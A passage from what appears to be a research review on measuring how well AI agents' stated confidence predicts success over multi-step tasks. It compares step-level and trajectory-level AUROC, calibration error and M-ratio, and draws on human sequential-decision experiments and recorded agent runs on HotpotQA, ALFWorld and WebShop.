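An "error so far" label has the same weakness because it never returns to "no error". Yang and colleagues instead propose labelling a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

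They also tested how well three existing grading models handle corrected errors. All the solutions had correct final answers, but some contained errors that the solver later corrected. The models had to judge whether each solution was correct.

| Grading model | Solutions without errors | Solutions with repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
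| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Each value is the share that a grader judged correctly. A researcher who labeled an agent's work with the weakest grader would reject most of the attempts in which the agent successfully corrected itself.

### Perfect step confidence and useless outcome confidence

The coin example is about calibration, but sensitivity also fails to carry over from steps to trajectories, as the following invented case shows.

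An agent makes 1,000 bookings of ten steps each. In every booking it makes one slip, such as misspelling a surname, and fixes it in the next step. It states 30% confidence in the step with the slip and 95% in each of the other nine. In half of the bookings it has also misread the request without noticing. All of those trips fail, and the rest succeed.

A judge who checks only whether each action did what the agent intended will count the slips as errors but not the misreadings. Under this judge's labels, every correct step has 95% confidence and every error has 30%, so the step AUROC is 1. But every booking, whether it succeeds or fails, has one step rated 30% and nine rated 95%, so the product of the confidences is always the same. Successful and failed bookings therefore tie, and the trajectory AUROC is 0.5.

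A stricter judge would also mark the step where the agent misread the request. The step AUROC would drop only to 0.83, because harmless slips outnumber the errors that matter by two to one, and the measure weights every error equally regardless of its effect on the outcome.

Other ways of combining the confidences don't help here. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the last, lowest or average confidence in a trajectory. The lowest is meant to reflect the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In the invented bookings, each of the three is the same for successes as for failures.

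For agents that repair their errors, the lowest confidence can even be higher in failed trajectories than in successful ones. Suppose the agent now reads every request correctly but catches its slip in only half of the bookings. When it catches the slip, it states 30%, fixes the problem and succeeds. When it misses the slip, it states 95% throughout and the trip fails. The step AUROC is a respectable 0.75, but the trajectory AUROC is 0 because the lowest confidence is 30% in every success and 95% in every failure.

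Conversely, suppose an agent states 90% confidence at every step of the trips that will succeed and 60% at every step of those that will fail. Its trajectory AUROC is 1, but its step AUROC is 0.5 if small errors are equally common in both kinds of trip. A high score at one level is therefore no evidence of a high score at the other.

The choice of rule can also change which agent appears better calibrated in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested one agent that keeps its earlier doubts in memory and another that also reconsiders actions when its confidence is low. On simulated household tasks, the agent with memory alone had the lower calibration error based on the last confidence (0.109 versus 0.174) but the higher error based on the lowest confidence (0.104 versus 0.093).

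Some methods don't use the model's stated confidence and instead add up its uncertainty about which action to choose at each step. Lin and colleagues point out that this total doesn't measure the chance of success either. An agent may be uncertain which of three flights to book because all of them would suit the traveller, or it may be certain and book the wrong one.

### A trajectory has no d′

The M-ratio needs a d′, which requires two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers. A booking has neither.

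The formula Φ(d′/2) gives the accuracy of an unbiased observer who makes one choice between two options. An agent's success rate also depends on the number of steps, the reliability of the websites and the agent's ability to repair errors. The formula would convert a success rate of 84% into a d′ of 2, but that number would not describe the evidence behind any decision. Treating success and failure as the two kinds of stimulus doesn't help either, because both d′ and meta-d′ would then come from the confidence ratings. Cacioli raises the same objection to using the M-ratio for open questions.

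In theory, we could also divide an agent's AUROC by the highest AUROC possible, which comes from ranking attempts by their true probability of success given everything known so far, P(Y = 1 | h_t). But this maximum changes as the task proceeds. It does so, for example, in a task of 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success and no repairs, when an ideal observer notices every error as soon as it happens.

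| Steps completed | Error-free attempts | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.81 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.00 |

The observer is equally good at noticing errors throughout. At the start, nothing distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that won't, so no observer could achieve an AUROC above 0.50. After 15 steps, an observer that had missed nothing would score above 0.81. An agent's AUROC may therefore rise during a task without the agent getting any better at judging itself.

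The information ratio that Cacioli uses for trivia questions doesn't require d′, and we can compute it from one confidence value and one outcome per attempt. But it compares the information in the confidence with the total uncertainty about the outcome, including uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet. The same ideal observer would therefore score 0 at the start, 0.38 after 10 steps and 1 at the end.

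To use the theoretical maximum with a real agent, we'd have to know P(Y = 1 | h_t), which is what outcome confidence is supposed to estimate. Soft rollout labels are one way to estimate this probability, using the share of continuations from that point that succeed. But a rollout starts from the true state of the task, including facts the agent can't see, such as a hotel being overbooked. The maximum would then be higher than any agent could reach from its own information. For people judging patches of light, signal detection theory solves this problem by assuming that the decision and the confidence use the same evidence, but nobody has an equally simple assumption for tasks in which evidence keeps arriving.

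### Many steps with one outcome

An experiment with 100 attempts of ten steps each produces 1,000 outcome confidences but only 100 outcomes. If the agent states the same confidence throughout each attempt, the data are equivalent to the earlier case of 100 trials copied ten times, and the usual formulas give a margin of error that is much too small.

Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the margin of error by resampling whole trajectories instead of single steps. In a test with 300 trajectories that averaged only 3.2 steps, this widened the margin for the calibration error slightly, from 0.027 to 0.032. The difference grows with longer trajectories.

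Resampling corrects the margin of error but not the AUROC, which can be misleading when attempts differ in length. Suppose successful attempts take two steps and failed ones take four, and the agent always states 90% confidence at step 1, 80% at step 2, 70% at step 3 and 60% at step 4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| Failed attempt | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

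Pooling all the steps gives an AUROC of 0.75, although the agent only counts its steps. Every pair ties at steps 1 and 2, so the AUROC at each of these steps is 0.5. Long attempts also influence the pooled result more. If the agent fails half the time, failed attempts supply two thirds of the steps.

A simple way to avoid this is to give each attempt a single confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarise the model's token probabilities over a whole attempt in 48 features, such as how they change from step to step, and fit a simple model that predicts success. Each attempt then has one confidence and one verdict, so the usual measures apply, with each attempt as a separate case. But this leaves far fewer cases, and each one requires a full run of the agent and a judgement of the result. Their comparison of fitting methods used between 100 and 400 attempts.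 The features, which include the number of steps, also describe finished attempts, so the confidence comes too late to stop a bad payment.

### Few attempts reach the late steps

Calculating AUROC separately at each step avoids mixing early and late confidences but leaves few data for the late steps. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up facts, in at most six steps each. The table shows how many attempts reached each step. The numbers of successes and pairs follow from the success rates that Lin and colleagues report.

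| Step | Attempts that reached it | Of those, later successful | Pairs for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 197 | 20,291 |
| 2 | 299 | 197 | 20,094 |
| 3 | 256 | 174 | 14,268 |
| 4 | 55 | 19 | 684 |
| 5 | 29 | 8 | 168 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 26 |

At step 6, the AUROC depends on two successful attempts. If one of them moved from the highest confidence to the lowest, the AUROC would fall by 0.5. Lin and colleagues calculated calibration errors only for steps that at least 30 attempts had reached, which excluded steps 5 and 6. They acknowledge that such late steps are the most likely to be miscalibrated.

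The shortage is worse for the product of conditional probabilities, because its factor for step t uses only attempts with no earlier error. With 300 attempts and a 95% chance of success at each step, about 113 attempts reach step 20 without an error. With a 90% chance, only about 40 do.

Running more attempts would reduce the noise, but the late steps would still come from an unusual group of attempts. Two thirds of all the attempts in the table succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached step 6. Questions that the agent could answer quickly had already dropped out. If the agent's AUROC were lower at step 6 than at step 1, its confidence might have become less informative, or success might just have been harder to predict on the remaining questions.

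## Human experiments on linked decisions and late feedback

In the datasets that Rahnev used, a person's decision on one trial never changed the right answer on the next. In other experiments, a later choice depends on an earlier one, or feedback arrives only at the end of a series of decisions. Most of these were designed to study how people use confidence, but they also show what might happen to the measures when decisions are linked.

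### Two decisions that must both be right

*Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2016) studied the simplest chain, which has two steps. People judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and then whether a second cloud was drifting up or down. They scored points only if both answers were right, and learned the result only after the second answer. The analysis covers three people, who each completed about 5,500 trials over nine days.

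The more confident people were in their first answer, the longer they took over the second and the more accurate they were. This is a sensible strategy when both answers must be right to score. Suppose extra time would raise the accuracy of the second answer from 70% to 80%. If someone is 95% sure of her first answer, the extra time adds 9.5 percentage points to her chance of scoring. If her first answer was a 50/50 guess, it adds only 5.

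Drifting attention could produce a similar pattern, since a tired person may do badly on both decisions. But the computer chose the difficulty of the first cloud at random, and that difficulty still affected the second decision. The effect also disappeared between the last decision of one trial and the first decision of the next, which did not share a reward.

Van den Berg and colleagues estimated people's confidence in the first decision from single-decision trials matched for difficulty, correctness and response time, because asking for it between the two decisions might have interrupted the sequence. In a test on single decisions, this method explained between 46% and 68% of the variation in each person's confidence ratings. The evidence that confidence guides the second decision therefore rests on a fairly rough estimate of confidence.

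If confidence changes how carefully people act, it can help bring about the success it predicts. Suppose someone's first answer is right 80% of the time whether her confidence in it is high or low, so her AUROC2 for that answer is 0.5. When her confidence is high, though, she takes more care with the second answer and gets it right 90% of the time instead of 70%. Both answers are then right in 72% of high-confidence trials and 56% of low-confidence trials. The same confidence has an AUROC of 0.59 when scored against whether both answers are right.

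### When the first answer determines the second

Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, linked the decisions more tightly by making the correct answer to the second question depend on whether the person got the first one right. Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, describe the rule that participants learn: the correct option in the second decision is on the right if the first answer was correct, and on the left if it wasn't.

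Someone who is 84% sure of her first answer should therefore expect the second correct option to be on the right with a probability of 84%. If p is her confidence in the first answer, the ideal decision criterion for the second, in standard deviations of her noise, is

c = −z(p).

When a participant is 50% confident, her criterion is 0. At 84% confidence it is −1, so she should answer "right" unless her evidence for "left" exceeds one standard deviation. Researchers can infer her confidence from the shift in her criterion, without asking her for a rating.

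Lisi and colleagues found that people used their confidence to improve the second decision, but less well than an ideal observer would. A model with a few discrete levels of confidence described their behaviour better. According to *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, an account by one of the researchers, two levels (high and low) were enough. If so, a detailed rating scale may capture distinctions that people can report but don't use in their next decision.

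Lisi, Pabst and Wood reanalysed earlier data and added two studies, with 21 and 23 people. People were underconfident when comparing numbers of dots. When they compared countries by GDP per person, their confidence was less biased but noisier. A weakness of the method is that it infers low confidence whenever the first decision has little influence on the second, even though someone might be very sure of her first answer and fail to use that knowledge.

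This does seem to happen. Constant, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, used the same rule with 21 people and also asked for confidence in the second decision. They compared two conditions that gave an ideal observer the same total information, one with a stronger first stimulus and the other with a stronger second stimulus. People were right slightly less often when the first stimulus was stronger (76% against 79% at the middle level of information), so they underused information from the first decision. They made better use of it in their confidence ratings. In a follow-up with 25 people, a two-second delay before the second decision didn't remove this difference.

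The experiment also comes closest to testing the M-ratio in a chain. The average M-ratio was 0.87 when the first stimulus was stronger and 0.71 when the second was. Constant and colleagues interpret the gap as further evidence that confidence ratings use earlier information better than decisions do. If they are right, a high M-ratio can partly reflect poor decisions. An agent that ignored its earlier doubts when acting but used them when reporting its confidence could get a higher M-ratio than one that used them for both.

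How researchers calculate the M-ratio may explain part of the gap. Suppose an ideal observer has a d′ of 2 for one stimulus and 1 for the other, and follows the rule perfectly. The M-ratios below are rough fits to her "right" answers.

| Second decision of an ideal observer | First stimulus stronger | Second stimulus stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% |
| AUROC2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| d′ from hit and false alarm rates | 1.4 | 2.1 |
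| M-ratio | about 1.1 | about 1.0 |

Her accuracy is the same in both conditions, and her confidence is equally informative, but her d′ differs by a third. When her first answer was probably correct, she leans towards "right" before she sees the second stimulus. The formula for d′ treats this as response bias, although it reflects knowledge. In the extreme case, the second stimulus contains no information and she always answers "right". She is still correct whenever her first answer was, and her confidence is still useful, but d′ can't be calculated because her hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%.

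AUROC2 doesn't have this problem, at least for an ideal observer. Nobody has shown that it is equally stable in people, who rely on the first stimulus to different degrees when they make decisions and when they give ratings.

Confidence can also carry over between different kinds of judgement. In Katayama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), *Neural mechanisms of confidence propagation in hierarchical partially observable decision-making*, 24 people played a version of blackjack with a hidden deck. On each trial they guessed which of two decks was in use and rated their confidence, then decided whether to draw a card and rated their confidence in that decision. The correlation between the two ratings within each person averaged 0.20. When people were surer about the deck, they were also surer about whether to draw, even for the hardest hands. Some carryover is reasonable, because a decision based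 on the right deck is more likely to be good, but it means the second rating isn't a separate measurement of the decision about drawing.

### Errors with two possible causes

Late feedback is often ambiguous. A traveller whose booking fails may have misread the timetable, or the airline may have changed it. In 2016, Purcell and Kiani studied this problem in an experiment where people judged the direction of moving dots while the rule linking directions to responses changed every few trials without warning. Negative feedback could mean that they had misjudged the dots or that the rule had changed.

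Confidence helps people tell these causes apart, as *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies* also notes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rule has just changed. If a person was 95% sure of the direction and gets negative feedback, that chance rises to 68%. If she was only 60% sure, it rises to 14%, because she may well have misjudged the dots. Purcell and Kiani found that people weighed negative feedback by their expected accuracy and accumulated this evidence over several trials before switching rules.

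Confidence is harder to score when the rule changes without the person noticing, because feedback then marks her correct judgements of direction as errors. If researchers scored an ideal observer's confidence in the direction against this feedback, an unnoticed change on 10% of trials would lower her AUROC2 from 0.80 to about 0.68 at a d′ of 2, even though her insight into her own perception would be as good as before. The lower score would be fair, however, if she was rating the chance that her response would be rewarded.

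### Overall estimates and ratings of progress

People also estimate how well they are doing over a whole series of decisions. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, compared these overall estimates with and without feedback. Without feedback, people underestimated their performance, although they did just as well as with it.

*Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* describes a task adapted from one of these experiments. In each block, people switched between two sets of six judgements about which box contained more dots. Each set was easy or difficult, and came with or without feedback. At the end of the block, they rated their overall performance on each set.

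The later paper *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* suggests that people can form a sensible overall estimate without getting feedback or being asked to rate each answer. But feedback can distort the estimate. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, researchers gave people more frequent positive feedback in some blocks and more frequent negative feedback in others, which shifted their overall estimates considerably (Cohen's d = 1.77) without changing their performance.

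An overall estimate differs from outcome confidence. Someone who expects to get 80% of six independent judgements right should give an overall estimate of 80%, but the chance that she gets all six right is only 26%. Overall estimates are also scarce, as the adapted task produces 144 decisions per person but only 24 overall ratings. Katyal and Fleming point out that with a single estimate, the gap between estimated and actual performance can't distinguish bias from sensitivity.

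Rating progress is closer to what an agent does when it states its outcome confidence halfway through a task. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. For algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually as people approached the solution. For insight problems, which depend on seeing the question in a new way, the ratings gave little indication that a solution was near.

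How confident people felt beforehand that they could solve a problem predicted their success on the algebra problems but not on the insight problems. Their predictions were also less accurate than predictions based on how difficult other people had found each problem. A measure of outcome confidence could therefore work well on tasks with visible progress and fail on tasks that depend on a single discovery, even for the same person.

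### The correlation between memory and learning

Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, compared a memory task with a reversal-learning task, in which each choice depends on earlier feedback. They analyzed data from 58 people. In the memory task, people picked which of two words they had seen before. In the reversal-learning task, they chose between two options, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. After 40 trials, the two options swapped reward rates. Metacognitive ability in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.37 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.59).

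That figure is for a measure Somatori and Kunisato devised, the precision of confidence, which describes how closely a person's ratings follow the values that a model predicts. In the learning task, the prediction depends on how different the two options seem, the previous rating and the person's general level of confidence. The formula doesn't directly include whether the choice was correct. Someone who rated almost every choice at 70% could therefore look very precise while having an AUROC2 close to 0.5. The correlation might partly reflect people's habit of using a narrow or wide range of ratings in both tasks.

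The M-ratio did worse in the same data. Its correlation between tasks was 0.13, with an interval that included zero. It also correlated with accuracy, at −0.40 in the memory task and 0.30 in the learning task. Somatori and Kunisato suspect that their 101-point confidence scale made meta-d′ hard to fit, because most points on the scale had no ratings. The memory task also had 80 trials, fewer than Rahnev's rough minimum of 100. Since the M-ratio did poorly in the memory task too, we can't attribute its poor results in the learning task to the links between choices.

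The human evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that people use confidence to guide later choices than for any measure of how sensitive that confidence is in a chain of decisions. None of these experiments degraded the confidence ratings for linked decisions by a known amount and checked whether meta-d′ and AUROC2 fell accordingly, as Rahnev did for separate decisions. None varied the strength of the links while keeping people's insight into their own decisions the same. The chains in the perceptual experiments also had only two decisions, and feedback came within seconds of the last one.

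## Measurements on recorded agent trajectories

A direct way to test an agent's confidence is to record its numerical confidence ratings as it works, without intervening, and compare them with the outcome. Researchers have done this with agents that answer questions, shop online and do chores in simulated houses. Some of these recordings run to 50 steps, far longer than the chains in the human experiments. But most of the scores combine easy tasks with hard ones and short attempts with long ones, which can raise or lower the scores regardless of how well the agent judges its own work.

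### Three hundred questions

Lin and colleagues tested an agent on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which answers usually require facts from several articles. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and had at most six steps per question. At each step, it either looked up an article or gave its answer, and it stated its step confidence and outcome confidence. The researchers recorded the agent's confidence at 954 points, called checkpoints. About 66% of the attempts succeeded.

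To measure calibration, Lin and colleagues sort all the checkpoints into ten bins by outcome confidence and calculate

checkpoint calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) |ȳₘ − r̄ₘ|,

where n is the total number of checkpoints, nₘ is the number in bin m, r̄ₘ is the average confidence in that bin, and ȳₘ is the share of its checkpoints that belong to successful attempts. This is the ordinary expected calibration error, except that each attempt contributes several confidences with the same outcome. Long attempts therefore count for more. Giving every attempt equal weight raised the error from 0.125 to 0.147.

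The agent's outcome confidence was compared with the product of its step confidences so far, and with a baseline logistic regression that estimates the probability of success from the step number alone. The outcome confidence was also recalibrated by fitting a curve that changes the values but never reverses their order.

| Prediction | AUROC | Checkpoint calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
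| Outcome confidence | 0.591 | 0.125 | 0.251 |
| Outcome confidence, recalibrated | 0.588 | 0.028 | 0.229 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.084 | 0.226 |
| Step number | 0.562 | 0.046 | 0.228 |

None of these predictions is good. About 63% of the checkpoints belong to successful attempts, and always predicting 63% would give a Brier score of 0.234, slightly better than the score for the agent's outcome confidence.

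The step number can predict success only because the AUROC pools checkpoints from all steps and the late checkpoints come mostly from failed attempts. The product of step confidences also shrinks as an attempt goes on, so part of its lead over outcome confidence may come from its dependence on the step number.

The agent's outcome confidence seems to reflect more than the step count. If the agent had stated its average confidence for each step regardless of the question, its AUROC would have been about 0.54 instead of 0.591.

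It is less clear whether outcome confidence is better than the step number. In resampled data, the AUROC of outcome confidence was higher by 0.045 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.112. This difference is larger than the one in the table because the baseline does worse when the researchers refit it to resampled attempts. After they corrected for twelve comparisons, the advantage of outcome confidence was no longer significant, but the advantage of the product still was. Lin and colleagues treat the comparisons on these data as descriptive. Two thirds of the attempts took exactly three steps, so the step number could not vary much.

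### The drift that pooling hides

The agent's outcome confidence averaged 64% over all 954 checkpoints, almost the same as the 63% of checkpoints that belonged to successful attempts. The results are very different when the steps are analyzed separately.

| Step | Average outcome confidence | Attempts that later succeeded | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
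| 2 | 63% | 66% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 45% | 13% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident by 0.166 at step 1 and overconfident by 0.320 at step 6. Its confidence fell after step 3, but its success rate fell much faster. Only 15 attempts reached step 6, but the shift toward overconfidence doesn't depend on them alone. The average gap (confidence minus success rate) was 0.38 higher at steps 4 to 6 than at steps 1 and 2, and the difference was positive in all 5,000 resamples.

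The pooled calibration error of 0.125 doesn't show this change of direction. Reporting the error at the worst step doesn't help much either. Among the steps with at least 30 attempts, the worst had an error of 0.289, 2.3 times the pooled value. But when Lin and colleagues simulated an agent that was perfectly calibrated at every step, the typical ratio was 2.2, because small groups produce large errors by chance. They recommend reporting the signed gap at each step, with the number of attempts that reached it.

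Recalibration reduced the pooled error to 0.028, but the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew. Someone who checked only the pooled figure would conclude that the agent was well calibrated, when it was still badly overconfident in the attempts most likely to fail.

Recalibration also needs little data. With only 25 labelled attempts, it reduced calibration error in about three quarters of the resamples. More labels didn't make the recalibrated confidence rank attempts any better than the original confidence did.

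### Total length gives away the outcome

Adding the total number of steps in each attempt to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, higher than that of any prediction in the first table. Attempts that took three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that took six succeeded 13% of the time.

However, the total number of steps in an attempt isn't known at step 2. The total also depends partly on the outcome, because an agent that can't find the answer keeps searching until it reaches the limit. Predicting failure from the total is therefore partly circular. A fair baseline can use only what is known when the prediction is made, such as the number of steps so far and the maximum allowed.

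The same problem affects graphs that show confidence a quarter or halfway through an attempt, because those points depend on the total number of steps. The first step of a three-step attempt is a third of the way through, so only attempts with at least four steps have a checkpoint in the opening quarter. Most of those attempts failed, so the agent looks overconfident in the opening quarter but underconfident at step 1, although both results come from the same recordings.

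### A newer model on the same questions

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google. It answered 72% of the questions correctly, but its checkpoint calibration error was 0.248, twice that of the older model. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 on average at the early checkpoints and 0.608 at the late ones, of which there were only 13.

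Gemini's attempts were short and similar in length, averaging 2.7 steps, so the step number was useless as a predictor (AUROC 0.495). Outcome confidence and the product of step confidences both ranked checkpoints significantly better than the step number did, even after the correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's confidence was therefore informative, although it was far too high.

### Fifty-step household tasks

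Because the question-answering attempts are too short to show what happens over a long task, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. They ran two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen succeeded in 51% of 512 attempts and Llama in 32% of 416. The researchers discarded another 96 Llama attempts because the simulator's planning program had stalled.

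| Prediction | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: calibration error | Llama: AUROC | Llama: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome confidence | 0.533 | 0.209 | 0.293 | 0.650 |
| Outcome confidence, recalibrated | 0.549 | 0.008 | 0.498 | below 0.001 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.193 | 0.662 | 0.093 |
| Step number | 0.755 | 0.021 | 0.768 | 0.009 |

For both models, the step number was clearly a better predictor of success than outcome confidence, because successful attempts finished early while failed ones ran towards the limit. Total length therefore leaks the outcome even more than it did on HotpotQA. Adding it to Qwen's baseline reduced the Brier score from 0.168 to almost zero.

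Llama's recalibrated confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated but does not separate successes from failures. The original confidence tended to be higher for failures than for successes. Recalibration must preserve the order of the confidences, so the best possible fit assigned roughly the same value to every checkpoint, about 11%, which is the share of checkpoints that came from successful attempts.

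An AUROC of 0.293 is far worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor that relied on Llama's confidence would do worse than one that ignored it. That is true if the monitor applies the same threshold at every step, but perhaps not if it compares attempts at the same step. The reported gaps imply that Llama's average outcome confidence rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten. Most of the attempts still running by then were failures, so high confidence was associated with failure when all steps were pooled.

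A made-up pair of attempts shows how misleading this can be.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 65% | 75% | – | – |
| Failed attempt | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

At steps 1 and 2, the successful attempt has the higher confidence, so the AUROC at each of these steps is 1, but pooling all six checkpoints gives 0.375. Llama's confidence may be just as bad within each step as it is overall, but we can't determine this from the pooled figure. The step number's score of 0.768 reflects only differences between steps, so the step number can't help choose between two attempts at step 10.

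### Opposite errors in step and outcome confidence

Outcome confidence rose relative to success in both household runs, as it had on HotpotQA. Qwen was underconfident by 0.117 in the first ten steps and overconfident by 0.420 in the last ten. Llama was overconfident throughout, by 0.301 at first and 0.832 at the end.

By contrast, both models were underconfident about their individual actions at all 50 steps. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues labelled a step as correct if it did not increase the number of further actions the simulator's expert planner would need to finish the task. Qwen's gap widened from −0.225 in the first ten steps to −0.311 in the last ten. Late in a task, the same agent underrated its current action and overrated its chances of finishing. Lin and colleagues liken this to a 2026 study of tool-using agents by Xuan and colleagues, in which one agent was also overconfident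 about some decisions and underconfident about others.

The labels also let Lin and colleagues find the first error in each attempt. Qwen's average confidence in the action that caused it was 86%, while its average over the first ten steps of all attempts was at most 78%, so step confidence evidently did little to flag these errors. In about 60% of the attempts with an error, the agent later recovered, meaning that the planner needed no more actions than before the error. Yet only 10% of all attempts with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps lost in undoing the damage. The figures for Llama were similar.

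### How strongly the steps depend on each other

Each model attempted the same household tasks several times, so Lin and colleagues could measure dependence between steps while holding the task constant. They calculated the correlation between getting a step right and having made no error before it. The result depended heavily on what they counted as a correct step.

| A step is correct if | Qwen | Llama |
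|---|---|---|
| The goal gets no further away | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The simulator allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The goal gets closer | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Under the loosest rule, about 96% of steps count as correct, which leaves little variation to measure, and Llama's correlation is compatible with zero. Both models show clear dependence under the other two rules.

Even weak dependence adds up over a long task. Multiplying Qwen's success rates under the loosest rule predicts that 49% of attempts will have no errors after 20 steps, but 62% had none. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. Some of this gap comes from differences in task difficulty, because the correlation was 0.079 across all tasks but only 0.035 between attempts at the same task.

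Using chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence can matter far more than dependence. When Qwen2.5-32B answered four mathematics problems in one conversation, the product of its confidences averaged 84%, but it got all four right in only 42% of the chains. That success rate would have been 37% if its answers had been independent. Dependence therefore raised the true success rate by 5 percentage points, while overconfidence raised the product by 47.

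### One confidence for the whole attempt

Giving each attempt a single confidence avoids mixing steps, but it requires a rule for combining the steps' confidences. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang and colleagues compare three simple rules on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that meets a customer's requirements. Without the aids they developed to improve it, the agent succeeded on 64% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 29% of the shopping tasks in WebShop.

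| Confidence used | ALFWorld: AUROC | ALFWorld: calibration error | WebShop: AUROC | WebShop: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Average of all steps | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Lowest of all steps | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

The last confidence separates successes from failures best in both settings. The lowest confidence has the smallest calibration error, probably only because the agent is overconfident and the lowest number is the least inflated. Choosing a rule by calibration error alone would therefore select the lowest confidence, which ranks attempts worst.

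The AUROC of 0.913 is much higher than the 0.533 that Lin and colleagues found for Qwen in the same simulated houses. The models and sets of tasks differed, but the main reason is probably when confidence was measured. At the last step, an agent can often see whether the apple is in the fridge, so its confidence largely reflects what has already happened. The 0.533 figure also includes confidences from the first steps. The last confidence is useful for deciding which finished jobs to check, but it comes too late to stop an agent that has gone wrong.

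Another weakness of using the lowest confidence is that long attempts have more chances to produce a low number. Suppose an agent has no insight and states 50% at a random 5% of its steps and 90% at the rest. If successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, then 40% of the successes and 92% of the failures contain at least one 50%. The AUROC of the lowest confidence is then 0.76, only because the failed attempts are longer. The low scores in the table suggest that this effect didn't help the rule much there, but it could easily make the rule look good in another dataset.

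### A model fitted to the whole run

Instead of using a fixed rule, Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression to 48 features of a finished attempt in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Most of these features come from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, but five describe the attempt's structure, including the number of steps and how much text each contained.

The tests used eight benchmarks and agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The table shows three of the benchmarks: SimpleQA (simple factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (extremely hard questions from many fields). The fitted model is the version that discards features of little value.

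| Confidence used | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error | GPQA: AUROC | GPQA: calibration error | HLE: AUROC | HLE: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated after the answer | 0.655 | 0.121 | 0.593 | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.656 |
| Word probabilities, last step | 0.699 | 0.101 | 0.614 | 0.424 | 0.604 | 0.686 |
| Word probabilities, whole attempt | 0.692 | 0.110 | 0.649 | 0.414 | 0.551 | 0.685 |
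| Fitted model | 0.752 | 0.068 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.644 | 0.031 |

The fitted model is the best in every column. Its AUROC is moderately better, by 0.03 to 0.11, than that of the other methods in the table, and its calibration error on HLE is about a twentieth of theirs. The lower calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because the other methods' results imply that only about 10% of the HLE attempts succeeded. Always stating 10% would give a Brier score of about 0.09, roughly the same as the fitted model's 0.090.

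The model's calibration also depends on the benchmark the researchers fitted it to. A version fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, separated right from wrong answers on HLE about as well as a version fitted to HLE (0.645 against 0.644), but its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the HLE version. The two benchmarks have very different success rates, so a score that ranks attempts well on both can still give the wrong probabilities on one.

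On GAIA, which tests assistants on tasks that need planning and several tools, a model fitted to the seven other benchmarks had a lower calibration error than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). With only 165 attempts at GAIA, neither difference is strong evidence.

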